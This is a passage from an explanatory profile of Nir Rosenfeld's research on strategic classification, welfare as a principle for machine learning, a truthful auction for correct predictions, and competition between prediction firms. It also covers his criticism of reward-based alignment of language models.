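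Neural networks are *universal approximators*, which means that a large enough network can come as close as desired to almost any boundary. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld prove that no class of universal approximators keeps this property when users respond. For example, if users can move a distance α, the set of people who end up approved can't fit inside a circle of radius α, and its boundary can't curve outwards more sharply than that circle.

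When users can move in response to the classifier, some classes of classifier that are otherwise too flexible to learn from data become learnable, because many different classifiers then lead to the same final decisions. In experiments on synthetic data, the best possible accuracy fell as the two groups overlapped more and users could move further, but when the groups overlapped heavily, it stayed well above what a linear classifier could achieve.

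### Other responses and the missing human data

In Horowitz and Rosenfeld's 2023 paper on causal strategic classification, changing a feature can also change the label, as when paying off a debt makes someone more likely to repay the next loan. Rosenfeld returned to causal effects in a 2026 paper. In his 2024 work on self-selection, users instead decide whether to apply at all.

All the experiments described here used a formula to simulate people's responses to a classifier. Many of the records are real, as is the Prosper network, but the people in them never saw the classifiers. The work therefore has less evidence of how people actually behave than the Harvard project on learned displays. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld list evaluation "on real humans and in the wild" among the remaining tasks.

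The simulations show that the methods work when users behave according to the formula, and the theorems hold under similar assumptions. Neither can establish what changing a feature would cost real applicants, or whether they would weigh costs this way at all. This gap is more serious because the 2024 paper proves that even a small mistake about costs can ruin an otherwise perfect classifier.

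## Who benefits from accuracy: current research and public position

Most of the strategic classification papers aim for accuracy first and add benefits to users afterwards, for example as an extra term in training. In their position paper *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2026), Rosenfeld and Haifeng Xu, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, reverse this order and treat accuracy as a means of making people better off. They first posted the paper in February 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

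They start from welfare economics, which studies how to share limited resources among people who each pursue their own interests. They argue that something is always scarce when a learning system deals with people. The scarce resource may be loans, jobs, places on a course, or correct predictions, since a model is rarely right about everyone. Training a model therefore helps decide who gets what, even if its designers never think of it that way.

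### Accuracy as a special case of welfare

Rosenfeld and Xu define social welfare as

E[w(x) u(x, y; π)].

Here π is a policy, a rule that decides who gets which resources, usually on the basis of a classifier's predictions. u(x, y; π) is the utility of a user with features x and label y under that policy, w(x) is the weight given to that user, and E is the average over the population. Choosing the weights is a value judgement, which Rosenfeld and Xu leave to a *social planner*, a real or imagined body that represents society's preferences and might, for example, give more weight to people on low incomes.

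If a correct prediction is worth 1 to everyone, a wrong one is worth 0, and all weights are 1, the formula gives the probability of a correct prediction, which is accuracy. Anyone who maximizes accuracy has therefore chosen a welfare function in which everyone gains the same amount from a correct prediction and counts equally.

That choice matters when people's gains differ. Suppose a correct prediction is worth 1 to 80 users and 5 to another 20.

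| Classifier | Correct among the 80 | Correct among the 20 | Accuracy | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy | 80 | 8 | 88% | 1.20 |
| Trained for welfare | 62 | 20 | 82% | 1.62 |

An average can still hide inequality. If two people have utilities of 1 and 9, their average is 5, which is higher than the 4.5 average of utilities 4 and 5, but a planner who cares most about the worse-off person would prefer the second outcome. In an appendix, Rosenfeld and Xu list other welfare functions for such planners, including the minimum utility and the geometric mean.

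Their main example is a school with money to help some of its students pass an exam they need to graduate. The school trains a model on records from earlier programmes to predict which students the aid would help, and then admits those students. Even if the model is accurate, four problems remain:

- The school counts successes without considering which students they go to.
- Some of the selected students may turn the offer down and leave places empty.
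- Competition for places favours students who are good at looking qualified.
- The model predicts whether aid will help a student pass, but not how much passing matters to that student.

Empty places and competition result from what Rosenfeld and Xu call *agency*, which ordinary training does not account for. People want things and use what they know to get them.

### Criticism of strategic classification and alignment

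Rosenfeld and Xu criticize strategic classification even though it takes agency into account, and their criticism applies to much of Rosenfeld's own work. They write that the field revolves around accuracy and usually treats users' behaviour as an obstacle. Some papers, including two that Rosenfeld co-wrote, consider transparency or cooperation with users, but even these tend to treat benefits to users as a by-product of pursuing accuracy.

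They also think the field's models don't fit its most common examples. In the usual model, a bank can approve everyone who reaches the required score. But if the bank has money for only 100 loans, an applicant who raises her score may displace another, and the required score rises as everyone tries harder. Finally, they describe the field as mostly theoretical. This is a fair description of Rosenfeld's papers on the subject, which simulate users' responses.

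Rosenfeld and Xu's criticism of language models is about *alignment*, which they define as tuning a model to better match human preferences. Most research treats alignment as maximizing a reward, usually a single score for each answer. They object that this work aims to benefit users but has not made welfare a design principle. In terms of their formula, a single reward function resembles accuracy, because using one means assuming that everyone has the same utility function.

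They add that researchers have largely overlooked the limits of what one model can do and the fact that users choose which model to work with. They mention recent exceptions, including work on several objectives at once and 2026 papers on users' agency and on competition between providers. This discussion takes up one paragraph and offers no training method to address the gap.

Rosenfeld had worked on language models before. *Instructed to Bias* (2023), which he co-wrote with Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, found that tuning GPT-3-era models on instructions and human feedback introduced or strengthened human-like biases, such as preferring a guaranteed prize to a risky one worth more on average.

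### Objections and replies

Rosenfeld and Xu argue against relying on better accuracy to solve these social problems, because every social system has scarce resources, whatever its technology, though they admit that they "may be proven wrong". The opposing view is that more data and better models might be enough, since large language models gained a wide range of abilities just from learning to predict the next word. Rosenfeld and Xu's argument is convincing for loans and school places, because better predictions don't create more of them. It is weaker when the scarce resource is accuracy itself, because a model that was right about everyone would end the scarcity.

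Another option is to keep economics separate, so that engineers improve predictions and policymakers decide how to use them. Rosenfeld and Xu accept that some separate work will be necessary, but they doubt it will be enough. They cite research on fairness in machine learning, which arose because social aims had to become part of training. That research also found that fairness constraints alone can't guarantee fair results, for instance when a model's effects build up over time.

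One alternative to welfare economics is social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Some researchers want to base alignment on it. Another alternative is the economist Amartya Sen's capabilities approach, which asks whether people are able to achieve what they seek and puts less emphasis on how much they value what they get. Rosenfeld and Xu see these approaches as complementary to theirs and want researchers to pursue several at once.

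They also list criticisms of their own approach, such as its assumption that people behave rationally and its need to compare one person's utility with another's. Saying the approaches complement each other doesn't solve the comparison problem, because nobody can calculate the average in their formula without putting different people's gains on a common scale.

### An auction for correct predictions

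Rosenfeld's most concrete proposal for finding out what people gain is the auction designed by Sadi and colleagues. Only users know how much a correct prediction is worth to them. A system could ask them and give more weight in training to those who report higher values, but users could exaggerate without penalty. Everyone would report the maximum, all the weights would be equal, and the system would again maximize accuracy.

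The auction removes the reason to exaggerate. Suppose a model can be right about A or B but not both, and a correct prediction is worth 5 to A and 3 to B. If both bid honestly, A wins and pays B's bid of 3. A would still pay 3 after bidding 10, and would lose the prediction by bidding 2. B could win by bidding 6, but would then pay 5 for a prediction worth 3 to B.

With m users, the bids b₁, …, bₘ become weights in training, which minimizes

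(1/m) Σ bᵢ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λR(f).

The model's prediction is the sign of the score f(x). R is a penalty, with strength λ, that keeps the model from fitting the training data too closely. A user pays nothing if the model is wrong about them, or if it would have been right even with their bid set to zero. Otherwise, they pay the smallest bid that would still have produced a correct prediction, with all other bids unchanged. The system finds this amount by retraining the model with different bids from that user.

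Honest bidding is the best strategy only if a higher bid can never turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. To prove that it can't, Sadi and colleagues plot the total loss of each possible model against one user's bid. Each plot is a straight line whose slope is proportional to the model's loss on that user. Training picks the model with the lowest line at the actual bid. As the bid rises, the lowest line can change only to one with a smaller slope, so the loss on that user never goes up.

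Only users in the training data may have to pay, and everyone who uses the finished model gets its predictions free. For linear classifiers with a standard penalty on large weights, the expected total payment stays below a constant, however many users take part. Users can owe a payment only if their own bid affects the prediction, which is possible only close to the decision boundary. Each person's influence shrinks as the data grow, so with ten times as many users, the zone where one bid can matter is about a tenth as wide and contains roughly the same number of people.

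Payments behave differently with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts a user's label by a weighted vote among the k most similar people in the data, including that user. Only k people vote, however large the data set, so a single bid can still decide the result. Sadi and colleagues prove that expected payments then grow at least in proportion to the number of users, provided k is large enough and similar people sometimes have different labels.

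The constant bound for linear classifiers assumes the penalty stays equally strong as the data grow. In one test where the penalty weakened with more data, about 20% of users paid at every sample size. That model was only 60 to 63% accurate, compared with about 70% for most of the others, which would give a designer another reason to avoid it.

The auction's main test on real records used census data from New Jersey to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The records don't show what a correct prediction was worth to anyone, so Sadi and colleagues simulated these values in two ways. When the values depended on weekly working hours, training for welfare instead of accuracy raised welfare by up to 5%, with little loss of accuracy. When higher earners had higher values, welfare rose by 23% and accuracy fell by 21%. At most about 20 users paid in the main payment tests.

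In the second setting, predictions improved for people earning over $50,000 and got worse for everyone else. The planner's weights in Rosenfeld and Xu's formula could counteract this, but the auction maximizes only the unweighted average. The size of the gains depends on the simulated values, so the results don't show how much real people would benefit.

Real bidders may not behave as the theory assumes. Sadi and colleagues cite experiments in which people bid dishonestly even though they knew honesty was their best strategy. They also warn that people with little money may be unable to bid what a prediction is worth to them, and that a small minority would pay for a benefit to everyone. They suggest the system could subsidize the payments.

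### Competing firms and changing populations

In *A Market for Accuracy*, Einav and Rosenfeld (2025) study firms that compete for users by predicting their labels correctly, unlike the auction, where a single system serves everyone. Each user picks at random among the firms that predict their label correctly. Suppose two firms use the same classifier, which is right about 80% of users, so each firm serves 40%. One then switches to a classifier that is right about only 70%, but these include the 20% whom its rival gets wrong. Its share rises to 45% and its rival's to 55%, and everyone now gets a correct prediction from at least one firm. In tests on criminal-justice and census data with two to six firms, competition raised the share of users for whom at least one firm was right by 17 to 64%. Einav and Rosenfeld also prove that when two firms choose from the same set of classifiers, neither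 can end up with more than two-thirds of the market. Firms need to know where their rivals are right to compete this way, so they recommend incentives or regulation to make models public. They assume that all firms have the same data and that users choose well, and they warn that real firms might collude or make it hard for users to leave.

In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) ask what happens when groups that get better predictions grow and the others shrink. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate for half its users and 80% accurate for the other half. Average accuracy starts at 85% and rises towards 90% as the second group leaves, although the model hasn't improved. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that the best-served group eventually takes over if the system never retrains. Retraining with the best possible classifier can create a balance between groups, but any small disturbance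 then pushes the population towards a single group. The imperfections of practical algorithms sometimes make coexistence stable, as in a test on images of digits with some wrong labels. A system can also deliberately protect a balance by giving less weight in training to a group that has grown too large. The theorems describe where a population ends up but not how fast, and the experiments used sets of images instead of groups of people, so the strength of this effect on real platforms is unclear.

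Two earlier papers also deal with conflicts of interest around learning systems. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2022) train a recommender system to suggest pauses before users lose interest. This increased long-term engagement in tests with simulated behaviour. In *Delegated Classification*, Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023) design contracts that pay a hired model-trainer only if the classifier's accuracy passes a threshold, giving the trainer a reason not to skimp on data.

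### Regulation and public statements

An appendix to the position paper lists what a social planner could do beyond choosing weights, though the paper doesn't argue for a particular law. The planner could find out what information a system has that its users lack, and pass it on to them. It could also subsidize people who would otherwise lose out. The list also includes setting standards, licensing, auditing, requiring disclosure and stress-testing. Rosenfeld and Xu want designers to build tools that let policymakers carry out their own policies, and to avoid imposing the designers' beliefs. They don't discuss what a designer should do if a policymaker's aims are harmful.

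Many of their recommendations are for other researchers. They want machine learning courses to teach welfare, reviewers to consider it when judging papers, and teams to compete on benchmarks that measure social value. They also want tests in real settings to eventually replace simulated behaviour.

The Technion announced a free public lecture by Rosenfeld, "Machine Learning in a Human World", at the Black Sheep Pub on 13 January 2026. He was to discuss whether learning systems really suit people, with examples of "more or less successful" attempts to build ones that understand humans. A web search in English found no public statement by him on catastrophic risks from AI.
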